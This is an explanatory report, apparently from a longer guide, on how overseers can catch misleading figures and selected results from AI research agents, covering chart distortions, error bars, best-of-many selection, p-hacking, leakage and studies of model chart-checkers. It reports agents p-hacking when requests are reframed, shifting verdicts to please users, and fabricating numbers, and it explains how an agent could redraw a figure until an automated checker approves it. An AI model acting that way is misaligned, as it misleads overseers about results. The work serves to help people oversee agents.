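Concerns about figures take much less time to resolve before publication than after. At the microbiology society's journals, staff spend an average of 1.5 hours on each concern before publication and up to ten hours afterwards.

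### What carries over to research agents

None of these rates predicts how often an agent's plots are wrong. Bik excluded bar charts and line graphs, the figures that most research agents produce, and Imagetwin could not check them during the microbiology society's pilot. The nearest human estimate comes from an analysis, cited by Bik and colleagues, that combined 18 surveys of scientists about their own conduct. It found that 1.9% admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. This estimate covers numbers as well as images, but it counts researchers rather than figures and relies on them to answer honestly.

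The forensic methods also transfer poorly to agents' figures. Suppose the agent in the recipe example invents an accuracy of 80.4% for the run that crashed. The plotting script draws that point with the same code as every other point, so the image contains no joins, patches or copied pixels. Image matching could still catch an agent that used one chart under two captions, but not one that drew a new chart from invented numbers. For agents that work with microscopes or blots, the tests of AI-generated images suggest that an overseer should not expect to recognise a forgery by eye.

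The ordinary causes of error probably also apply to research agents. A scientist who leaves a placeholder in a figure or opens the wrong folder makes much the same mistake as an agent that plots an outdated results file. Bik's finding about repeat cases may apply even more strongly to agents, because a laboratory can run many copies of one agent with the same instructions and tools. An overseer who finds a fault in one report therefore has good reason to check the others for it.

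Agents have a large advantage over human laboratories because their records can be complete. Editors could resolve most image concerns because authors still had their originals or could explain the mistake, but the process took an average of 14 emails and sometimes as many as 42. Hartung and colleagues want journals to collect original data before publication, since it may be impossible to recover later. If someone sets up the recording before the experiments start, the computer running an agent can save every command and output as the work happens and store them where the agent cannot change them. An overseer could then look up the crashed run instead of trying to infer it from the pixels.

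## How can a plot of correct numbers mislead?

A plot of correct numbers can mislead because people tend to take in its lengths, slopes and gaps before they read the numbers, and whoever draws the plot decides how long, steep or wide these features are. This can happen without intent to deceive. For example, plotting libraries usually fit the vertical axis of a line chart to the data, so a change of a tenth of a point can fill the frame if the data contain no larger change.

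### Cut axes and log scales

Suppose an agent compares two training recipes that reach accuracies of 81% and 82%. On a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, the second bar is 1.2% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 80%, the bars are one and two units high, so the second is twice as tall as the first.

The statistician Edward Tufte proposed measuring this with the lie factor, which is the size of an effect in the graphic divided by its size in the data. Here the graphic shows a difference of 100% and the data show a difference of 1.23%, so the factor is 81. If the smaller value is *a* and the axis starts at *c*, the factor is *a* / (*a* − *c*), which grows quickly as *c* approaches *a*. An axis that started at 70% would give a factor of about 7.

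Starting every axis at zero would instead hide small differences that matter. An improvement from 99.0% to 99.5% accuracy halves the number of errors, yet two bars drawn from zero would look the same. For small differences, an agent can plot points instead of bars, because readers judge points by position rather than length. The overseer also needs to compare the gap with the noise. In the recipe example, accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so single runs of two equally good recipes would differ by one percentage point or more about one time in six.

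A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. This is often the best way to show quantities that span a wide range, but it changes what a straight line means. Suppose accuracy is 70%, 72%, 74% and 76% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of computing. With hours on a log scale, the points form a straight line that looks like steady progress. But the last two percentage points of accuracy took 900 extra hours, and if the trend continues, the next two will take another 9,000. Bars on a log scale are more misleading, because the scale has no zero and the length of each bar depends on where the agent starts the axis.

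### Smoothing, time windows and averages

Accuracy jumps up and down during training, so many tools draw a smoothed curve. In one common method, each plotted value is 90% of the previous plotted value plus 10% of the new measurement. If the measurements vary randomly around a steady level, this reduces their standard deviation by about 77%. Smoothing can also hide brief failures. A collapse from 80% to 60% that lasted for one measurement would appear as a dip to 78%. An agent can avoid the problem by drawing the raw measurements faintly behind the smoothed line.

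The agent also chooses where a curve starts and stops. If a new method learns faster at first but the old one overtakes it after 12,000 training steps, a plot that ends at step 10,000 makes the new method look clearly better. The overseer can't tell from the image what happened next, and so has to ask whether the runs continued past the last plotted step.

Averages can hide differences between runs. If one method scores 80% on all five runs and another scores 90% on four and 40% on the fifth, both average 80%. A bar chart would show two equal bars, although the second method usually does better and occasionally fails badly. Plotting each run as a point would show the difference and take no more room. Averages can also hide differences between tasks. An average gain of two points across ten tasks may come from a 20-point gain on one task and no gain on the other nine.

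A result can also look better than it is because the figure has no baseline. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models can tell whether a chart is misleading. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, classified 73.7% of a set of real charts correctly, which would look respectable plotted as a single bar. But about 70% of the charts were misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would have done nearly as well.

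### What an error bar stands for

Suppose an agent trains a classifier with five seeds and gets an average accuracy of 81%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. It can draw three different error bars from the same five results.

| What the bar shows | Calculation | Length on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.0 points |
| Standard error | 1.0 / √5 | 0.45 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.776 × 0.447 | 1.24 points |

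The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary, and it stays about the same as the agent adds runs. The standard error estimates how far the average of these five runs is likely to be from the average over all possible seeds, so it shrinks with more runs. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the average over all possible seeds 95% of the time.

The multiplier 2.776 comes from Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for the noise being only roughly estimated from five runs. An agent that used the more familiar 1.96 would get a bar of 0.88 points, which is too short. With seven or more runs, the confidence-interval bar becomes shorter than the standard-deviation bar.

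The choice of error bar can change the apparent result. Suppose a second recipe averages 82% over five seeds, with the same spread. If the agent draws standard errors, the bars run from 80.55% to 81.45% and from 81.55% to 82.45%. The bars don't touch, so the improvement looks reliable. The other two kinds of bar overlap widely. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence that the second recipe is better. An overseer who mistook unlabelled standard errors for confidence intervals would think the evidence was strong.

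Even a labelled error bar covers only the variation that the agent measured. If the agent tests all five classifiers on the same 10,000 pictures, the error bar does not show how the score might change with different pictures. At an accuracy of about 80%, the choice of pictures adds a standard error of roughly 0.4 points.

### The bars at the GPT-5 launch

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced its model GPT-5 in a livestream, using bar charts to compare it with earlier models. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that one chart had bars of the same height for 69.1% and 30.8%, and a taller bar for 52.8%. The 52.8% was a GPT-5 score, so the chart made it look better than an older model's 69.1%. On another chart, about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

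Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the errors in the GPT-5 launch charts a "mega chart screwup". VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* says he blamed "human error" by people who had been working late, and said that the accompanying blog post and technical documentation were accurate. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* adds that he did not blame AI. He said that one chart had the right numbers but the wrong bars, and that another slide had wrong numbers. FlowingData had noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had made the charts with ChatGPT.

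Viewers could catch the mistake because each bar was labeled with its value, which they could compare with its height. A plotting script that takes the height and the label from the same stored number would not normally produce such a mismatch. If one appears in a research agent's figure, the agent may have typed in a value, edited the image or used an image generator.

In a collection of 2,604 charts built by Tonglet and colleagues, the most common fault was also a mismatch between labels and sizes, which affected 32% of the charts. Truncated axes affected 9%. Many of the charts came from websites where people post bad examples, so these shares do not apply to charts in general.

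### How people read distorted charts

In *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey and colleagues (2015) gave some people an honest chart and others a distorted chart of the same data, then asked both groups the same question. The distortions included truncated axes, bubbles with areas out of proportion to the values, and upside-down axes. People who saw the distorted charts tended to misjudge the size of a difference or, with an upside-down axis, the direction of a trend. Tonglet and colleagues cite this as one of several experiments in which such charts easily deceived people.

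A published chart of gun deaths in Florida had zero at the top of its vertical axis, so the line fell as deaths rose. Someone who read the axis carefully would get the right answer, but readers are used to down meaning less, as it does on most line charts. Research plots carry a similar risk when they mix measures on which higher is better, such as accuracy, with measures on which lower is better, such as error.

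The evidence is mixed for the broader claim that a chart can persuade people even if it adds no information. In *Blinded with Science*, Tal and Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a drug worked if the text about it came with a trivial graph. They suggested this was because graphs look scientific. In replications by Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), however, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone.

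The failed replication does not weaken the evidence on distorted charts, because it tested a different effect. Tal and Wansink studied whether including a graph increases belief, while Pandey's team studied whether a graph's design changes what people think the data are. On this evidence, an overseer has good reason to check how an agent drew its plots, but little reason to distrust a report merely because it contains them.

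### How models read distorted charts

Many research agents already use a vision-language model to check their own plots, so it matters whether the same devices mislead these models. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models. Upside-down axes shifted the answers of all ten, stretching or squashing the chart affected nine, and truncating the axis affected seven. However, a shifted answer is not always worse, and models also make mistakes on undistorted charts.

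*Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, July 2026), a larger study by the same team, separates these effects. The researchers drew 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight misleading devices. Both charts in a pair used the same data, but one contained a single misleading device. The researchers asked ten models the same question about both charts, without warning them, and calculated the correct answer from the data table.

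Each question had seven ordered answers, for example from a strong decrease to a strong increase. The researchers measured a model's error on each chart as the number of steps between its answer and the correct one, then subtracted the error on the honest chart from the error on the misleading one. If the correct answer was option 3 and the model chose option 4 for the honest chart and option 6 for the misleading one, the misleading device added two steps of error. The model's **deception score** is the average of these differences over all pairs of charts.

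Upside-down axes had by far the largest effect, adding between 1.97 and 2.61 steps for eight of the models, but only 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cut axes added at most 0.66 steps. Stretching and squashing, which had affected nine models in the earlier test, had a statistically significant effect on only one. The two studies used different sets of models, so a distortion that misleads one generation may not mislead the next. A model can also score low without reading the charts correctly, because giving the same wrong answer to both charts would score zero.

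As a remedy, the researchers then had each model write a structured description of the chart, including its axes and values, and answer the question using both the description and the image. This lowered the scores of eight of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell from 0.099 to 0.024. It raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest model. Flash sometimes misread a value while writing the description. In other cases it correctly wrote that an axis was upside down but still based its answer on the slope as drawn.

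Most of those models date from 2025. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on 305 questions about misleading charts, each with a wrong answer that matched the chart's false impression. The model answered 70.5% correctly and chose the matching wrong answer on 19.3%. The team then had it inspect enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes before it saw the question, and compare what it found with text extracted from the chart. Accuracy rose to 81.3%, and the share of answers that matched the false impression fell to 9.5%.

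### When an agent acts on what it reads

A misread chart does more harm if an agent acts on it. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (October 2026), Li, Han and colleagues tested agents that had to open a web page, study a chart and submit a decision, such as which region should get priority. They ran thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 140 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether the chart was clean or misleading.

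The agents succeeded on 77.4% of tasks with clean charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the misleading charts, with 54.3%. In 689 cases an agent solved the clean version of a task but failed the misleading version, and in 616 of these it chose the action the misleading chart favoured. Part of the drop comes from labels, notes and data selection rather than how the charts were drawn. In 34 of the 140 pairs, the misleading chart had a label or note that the data did not support, and in another 26 it showed only selected categories or dates.

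Claude Opus 4.7 caught its own mistake when asked to flag the largest source of a city's water. The misleading chart made groundwater look largest, and the model selected it. It then listed the values as 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, and changed its choice before submitting. As with the GPT-5 bars, the error could be corrected because the chart included the numbers.

General warnings helped little. When the researchers told six of the models that a chart might be misleading and that they should verify its axes and labels, average success on misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. Li and colleagues also gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 a checklist for verifying charts. With the checklist, it solved 60 of 140 tasks, up from 57. It solved 20 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously solved.

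### Why a chart reader that errs cannot certify a chart

A checker can certify a chart only if it is reliable enough that the overseer can accept its approval without looking further. OpenAI's o3 fell short of this standard when Tonglet and colleagues tested it. It caught 90% of the misleading charts in a set of real charts from the web, but only 69% of those made with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Judging from its other scores, it also wrongly flagged about a third of the Matplotlib charts that were not misleading.

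Suppose an overseer used a checker with those Matplotlib error rates on 1,000 figures, 100 of them misleading. It would approve about 600 honest figures and 31 misleading ones. The share of misleading figures would fall from 10% before the check to about 5% among those approved. The check would help the overseer decide which figures to examine first, but approval would be far from a guarantee that a figure is honest. Newer models probably make fewer errors, which would lower the 5%, but the same reasoning would apply.

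Approval means even less if the agent can keep redrawing a figure until it passes. If each new version of a misleading chart had an independent 31% chance of passing, one would pass within three attempts about two times in three. The real chance may be lower because successive versions resemble each other, but the misleading charts that pass will tend to have faults the checker cannot detect.

Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help much. About nine in ten of the web agents' failures followed the false impression, so the errors were mostly not random. If several models tend to rely on the slope of a line, they can all give the same wrong answer, and a majority vote would then confirm it.

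For some devices, an overseer can check a chart without reading the image. Tonglet and colleagues wrote a program that applies fixed rules to a chart's axis data, such as whether an axis starts at zero or runs backwards. With exact axis data for the Matplotlib charts, 99.7% of its warnings were correct. A research agent's plotting script and the values it loads can supply the same kind of data, so an overseer can run this check on every figure with little effort. However, the program caught only 52% of the misleading charts, because its rules cover only six of the twelve devices. Rules about axes can't detect a curve that stops too early, a missing baseline or an error bar with the wrong name. To find those, the overseer has to know what the agent calculated and what it left off the plot.

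## How does picking the best of many results make noise look like progress?

In the recipe example, none of the 100 changes helped, so each run scored 80% plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About half of the runs scored above 80% by luck. The best-so-far line shows only the highest score up to each point, so it rises even though the recipe has not improved.

### The best of 100 equally good runs

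How far the line rises depends on the noise and on the number of runs, N. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the average. The best of N independent runs stays below that level only if all N runs do, which has probability Φ(x)^N. For 100 runs, this probability is one half when x is about 2.46, so in half of all such searches the best run scores more than about 2.46 standard deviations above the average.

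The average winner is slightly higher, because a few winners are exceptionally lucky. This average has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists precise values for up to 200 runs. For 1,000 runs, the table below uses an approximate formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. Multiplying each value by the noise of 0.5 points gives the apparent gain.

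| Runs | Average winner, in standard deviations above the mean | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points |

After 100 useless changes, the agent will typically report an accuracy of about 81.25%. The line also has a convincing shape. Each of the first n runs is equally likely to be the best so far, so run n sets a record with probability 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 gives about five records, most of them early. The line reaches about 60% of its final height in the first ten runs and then flattens, much as it would if the agent had found the easy improvements first.

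An ordinary significance test of the winning run would strengthen the false impression. If the agent had picked one run in advance, the chance that it would score at least 1.25 points above the average would be about 0.6%, so such a score would look like strong evidence. But the chance that at least one of 100 runs scores that high is about 46%.

### When some of the changes do help

Most real searches include some changes that help and some that harm. Suppose the true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The gain the agent observes, *x*, is the true effect *θ* plus the noise *ε*. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of *x* is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, and its standard deviation is 0.559. The best of 100 observed gains will be about 2.51 × 0.559 = 1.40 points.

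To find out how much of this is real, take all the changes with the same observed gain *x* and average their true effects. If *θ* and *ε* both follow normal distributions (bell curves), that average is a fixed fraction of *x*, equal to the covariance of *θ* and *x* divided by the variance of *x*. The noise is unrelated to the true effect, so the covariance of *θ* with *θ* + *ε* is simply the variance of *θ*. This gives the shrinkage factor:

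Var(*θ*) / (Var(*θ*) + Var(*ε*)) = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2

The agent picks the winner using only *x*, so the same fraction applies to the winner. On average, 0.2 × 1.40 = 0.28 points of its gain are real and the other 1.12 are luck. If the overseer reruns the winning recipe with new seeds, they should expect about 80.3%, not 81.4%.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Their remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as a group and moves each estimate towards the group's typical value, with larger adjustments when the estimates are noisier.

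The factor of 0.2 depends on the true effects following a bell curve. If nearly all changes do nothing but one in a thousand adds five points, shrinking an observed five-point gain to one point would be a mistake, because noise of 0.5 points almost never produces a gain that large. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives each experiment its own shrinkage parameter to allow for a few unusually large effects.

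If the agent had instead used its 100 runs to try 25 changes with four seeds each, averaging over the seeds would have cut the noise to 0.25 points and raised the shrinkage factor to 0.5. The winner would show a gain of about 0.69 points, roughly half as large as before, but the real part of that gain would be larger, at about 0.35 points.

### Trying several analyses

A researcher can also try several analyses of one experiment and report one that gives the wanted result as if it were the only one tried, which is called **p-hacking**. This produces false positives, which are tests that find an effect where none exists. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a single test of a useless treatment has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

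Analyses of the same data overlap, so their errors are not independent. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulation to measure how often flexible analysis produces false positives. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting with 20 observations per group, and analysed each sample in several ways that a psychologist might. They counted a false positive if any of these analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

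| What the researcher is free to choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to test, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each choice seems minor, and a researcher could defend any of them. The team looked through about 30 psychology articles and found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can easily settle on whichever gives the better result.

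Stopping as soon as a result is significant also inflates the false positive rate. In a simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per group, tested after each additional one, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This procedure gave a false positive 22% of the time. An agent that keeps adding seeds until a difference becomes significant would have the same problem.

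To show what such freedom allows, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. When they adjusted for the age of each student's father, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The data were real and the statistical method was standard, but the song could not have caused the difference in age.

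Many scientists admit to such practices. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2018 survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Austria, Britain, Croatia and the United States. Of those asked, 38% in Denmark and 43% elsewhere said that their recent publications involved p-hacking or undisclosed data dredging. For cherry-picking results that supported a hypothesis, the figures were 41% and 48%.

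These percentages count people who had done it at least once. Across all 25 practices in the survey, the estimated share of publications affected was about a third as high. Only 22% of the invited researchers in Denmark and 4% of those elsewhere completed the survey, so the true rates could differ considerably. Still, in the surveys mentioned earlier, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data. If agents fail in the same proportions as people, an overseer will see selected results far more often than invented ones.

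### One analysis, many possible paths

A researcher can get the same inflated error rate after running only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a researcher who looks at the data and chooses one sensible analysis to run, but would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The **garden of forking paths** is the set of analyses the researcher might have run. Unlike p-hacking, it involves no search and no discarded results.

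Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher has data on equal numbers of men and women. She tests only whichever group appears to show the larger effect. She runs one test at the 5% level, but her chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if she had tested both groups and reported the better result.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise her for an analysis she never ran, because a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur and so depends on what she would have done with those data. They add that the problem would be minor in a field with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. The recipe search has none of these, since its effects are small, each change gets only one run and the results are noisy.

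Researchers can let their results influence their analysis choices without noticing. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, scientists explain why they lost confidence in their own published findings, and seven describe some form of undisclosed flexibility. One of them, Lucas, excluded data for a reason that still seems compelling, but would not have rechecked the data if the first analysis had given the desired result. An agent does the same if it checks a run for bugs only when the score is disappointing. Even if every exclusion has a sound reason in the log, the average of the remaining runs will be too high.

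How much the choice of analysis matters depends on whether one looks at statistical significance or effect size. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) re-examined a project in which 73 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' estimates, 25% were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and 58% were not significant, so someone who wanted either answer could have found a defensible analysis that gave it. But 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037 on a standardised scale, so the teams largely agreed that any effect was tiny. A chart that counted significant results would therefore make the teams appear to disagree more than a chart of their estimates would.

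*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered a broader range of questions, taking one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. The published conclusions therefore usually held when other analysts made their own reasonable choices, though the effect sizes often changed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found much of the same variation among AI agents.

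### Results that stay in the drawer

**Publication bias** occurs when studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing. The published studies may all be honest and correctly analysed. If 20 laboratories test the same useless treatment and only the one with a false positive publishes, the only study in the literature is wrong even though nobody p-hacked.

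Researchers can rarely measure this bias, because they don't know how many studies went unpublished. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) measured it by following 221 survey experiments from one US programme that recorded every study it ran. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, which show no clear effect. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* repeated the analysis on later projects from the same programme and found a substantially smaller bias, which arose because researchers chose not to write up insignificant results.

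That improvement may not be typical. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

Research agents learn from this literature and search it for ideas. Chauhan argues in *Dead Science Walking* that they will inherit its bias and add to it, and estimates that a three-stage pipeline of retrieval, generation and automated evaluation could multiply the distortion by 2.18. An increase is plausible, but the multiplier is based on first-order estimates and is less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

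### How the same selection enters machine learning

Machine-learning papers often compare average scores without a significance test, but they leave just as many chances to pick a favorable result. The simplest way is to report only the **best seed**. In the example, an agent that trains the unchanged recipe with five seeds and plots only the highest score raises its reported result by 0.58 points on average.

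An agent can also select within a single run. A **checkpoint** is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and accuracy varies somewhat by chance from one checkpoint to the next. Picking the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy therefore inflates the reported figure. The effect is smaller than with separate runs because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. The agent can avoid it by using one set of pictures to choose the checkpoint and another to measure the accuracy it reports.

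An agent that runs several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) can report only the favourable ones. A method that makes no difference should beat its baseline by chance on about five benchmarks out of ten. A bar chart of those five would show only wins, and every number in it would be correct.

An undertuned baseline is harder to notice, because the bias comes from runs the agent didn't do. Suppose the agent tries 100 settings for its new method but only ten for the old one, and reports the best result for each. Even if every setting of both methods is equally good, the new method will lead by about 0.5 points, because its best result comes from 100 tries instead of ten. In practice the lead would often be larger, since tuning also brings real gains that the baseline missed. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* lists improper comparisons with baselines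 among the reasons machine-learning results fail to reproduce.

These choices multiply. An agent that tries ten settings with five seeds each and reports the single best score has chosen from 50 results, even if it describes the search as ten experiments.

### Test data that leak into training

**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before the test. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to giving away the answers before an exam. The obvious case is training on the test set. *Bad Machine Learning Makes Bad Science* adds subtler cases, such as the same data appearing in both the training and test sets, or choosing the model's input variables by how well they work on the test set.

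*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list at *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts of known cases depend on where people have looked and don't show how common leakage is. According to AI Snake Oil, the total is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the studies sampled.

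Repeating a run with new seeds exposes a lucky score but not leakage, which raises the score every time. With leakage, ten seeds would give ten high scores and a short error bar, so the figure would look more trustworthy than one without leakage.

A search for the highest score also tends to find leaks. If 99 of 100 changes to the recipe do nothing, and the other adds five points because a bug lets test pictures into the training set, the best-so-far line will jump at that change and stay there. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* reports a similar pattern in human research. It examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Only the four that claimed machine learning outperformed an older statistical method had errors, and all the errors were forms of leakage. The researchers had to read the code to find the errors, because none could have been inferred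 from the papers' text.

### What cheap, fast experiments change

When experiments take less effort to run, there are more results to pick from. *Language Model Hacking* makes this point about research that uses language models to analyse text, where almost anyone can now try many configurations and researchers often don't report their choices. An agent can try a thousand changes in the time a person would need for ten.

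But the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of runs. In the recipe example, it would reach about 1.9 points after 10,000 runs and 2.4 points after a million. Noise of this size can't explain a ten-point improvement, which must come from a real advance or from a fault such as leakage. The risk of mistaking noise for progress is greatest where real improvements are small, as they often are in a mature recipe.

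When runs take little compute, retesting the winner is also practical. Training the winning recipe with 20 new seeds would estimate its average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.11 points, which is precise enough to show that a gain of 1.25 points was luck. The new runs must not be used to choose the winner. Held-out tests and rules fixed in advance rely on the same principle.

An overseer doesn't experience an agent's failures firsthand. A scientist who spends a year on 100 experiments knows that 99 of them led nowhere, even if the published paper leaves them out. When an agent runs the 100 experiments overnight, it may be that no human ever sees the failed ones. The file drawer problem, in which failed results go unreported, then occurs within a single project, and only the log shows how many failures there were.

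Leaving runs out of a report changes what the result means. Suppose the agent reports a gain of 1.25 points and mentions ten runs. An overseer who knows the noise level can calculate that the best of ten useless changes would do that well only about 6% of the time, and might reasonably adopt the recipe. If the log contains 100 runs, that chance is 46%.

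## Do research agents p-hack, and what pushes them to?

Research agents sometimes select favorable results, even when nobody asks them to. In experiments, they refused plain requests for a significant result but complied when the same request sounded like ordinary scientific practice. Some also picked out lucky results when they struggled to find the improvement their task called for.

### Requests for a significant result

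*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Asher and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, which write and run their own code, as statistical analysts. The agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Asher's team varied how they framed the research and increased the pressure to find statistically significant results in steps.

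The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and treated the request as scientific misconduct. But they complied when a prompt presented the same task as a way of reporting uncertainty, and worked systematically through different specifications. A **specification** is one complete set of analysis choices, such as which observations to drop and which other factors to adjust for.

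The new wording probably works because it resembles good practice. A careful researcher also tries several reasonable specifications, but reports the full range of estimates rather than only the favourable end, as a p-hacker would. The estimates rose most where the study design left the analyst the most freedom. A study that has to adjust for differences between groups usually leaves much more freedom than a randomised experiment.

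An overseer could make such a request without meaning to. In the recipe example, "What is the largest gain these data could support?" sounds like a question about uncertainty, but an agent could answer it by trying every checkpoint, metric and exclusion rule and plotting the highest result.

### Same estimates, different verdict

An agent can also run a sound analysis and then draw the conclusion the user wants. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave agents the immigration question that 73 human teams had studied. Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) each completed the task 20 times from scratch.

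The researchers looked separately at the estimates, the verdict, and the decision rule for getting from the estimates to the verdict. For example, the hypothesis might count as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. A prompt that pushed the agent to confirm the hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's verdicts but had no comparable effect on its estimates. The same prompt had little effect on Codex.

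*Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post for developers, reports that the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% under one prompt to 90% under another. The agent left out its decision rule instead of loosening it. In such a case, a plot of the estimates would look much the same under either prompt and only the conclusion beside it would change, so replotting the data would not expose the problem. The overseer would have to apply the decision rule to the estimates.

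A confirmatory prompt did sway Codex on a different task. The same blog post describes SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test in which agents judge whether published social science results can be reproduced. With the prompt, Codex's accuracy on reproducible results rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, but its detection of non-reproducible ones fell from 90% to 60%. Both changes are consistent with Codex becoming more inclined to call any result reproducible. An overseer who tested the prompt only on reproducible results would think it had improved the agent.

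### Changes of fact and changes of tone

Balani and Panda removed the statistical work altogether. They gave a language model a fixed summary of results and asked it to explain what the results showed. There were four summaries:

- a real effect
- a confounded result, where another factor explains an apparent effect
- an informative null, with enough data to conclude that there is little or no effect
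- an underpowered null, with too little data to tell

Each summary came with one of four instructions: a neutral one, a request for honesty, an instruction to search hard for anything significant, or an instruction to be brutally critical. None called for a false statement. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in all, and a judge model compared each response with the correct interpretation. In the table, the first number is the share of responses with a wrong claim about the data, and the second is the share marked as having a changed tone.

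| Data | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10% | 3%, 47% | 97%, 100% |
| Confounded | 0%, 7% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 13% | 0%, 83% |
| Informative null | 0%, 0% | 0%, 7% | 0%, 90% | 7%, 100% |
| Underpowered null | 3%, 3% | 13%, 7% | 100%, 97% | 70%, 100% |

The instruction to seek significance almost never made the model claim an effect that wasn't there. Every response on the underpowered data was wrong. Most correctly declined to claim an effect, but then called the result a clean or credible null, which the study was too small to establish. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that made a result look better than the data allowed.

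The critical instruction, which told the model to look only for weaknesses, did more harm. The model cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing the sample size or results that looked suspiciously even. An overseer who asks one agent to find fault with another's figure therefore risks rejecting a real improvement.

The model made no wrong claims about the confounded data under any instruction. This may be because the summary already marked the effect as failing its robustness check, which left the model little to work out. But the summary of the real effect marked it as passing, and the model still made wrong claims about it under the critical instruction.

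The tone percentages are less reliable than the others. The judge was supposed to mark a change as "tone only" when the claim was still correct, but it often gave that mark to responses whose claim it had also marked as incorrect. The percentages are best read as how often the tone changed, whether or not the claim was correct.

### Selection without a request

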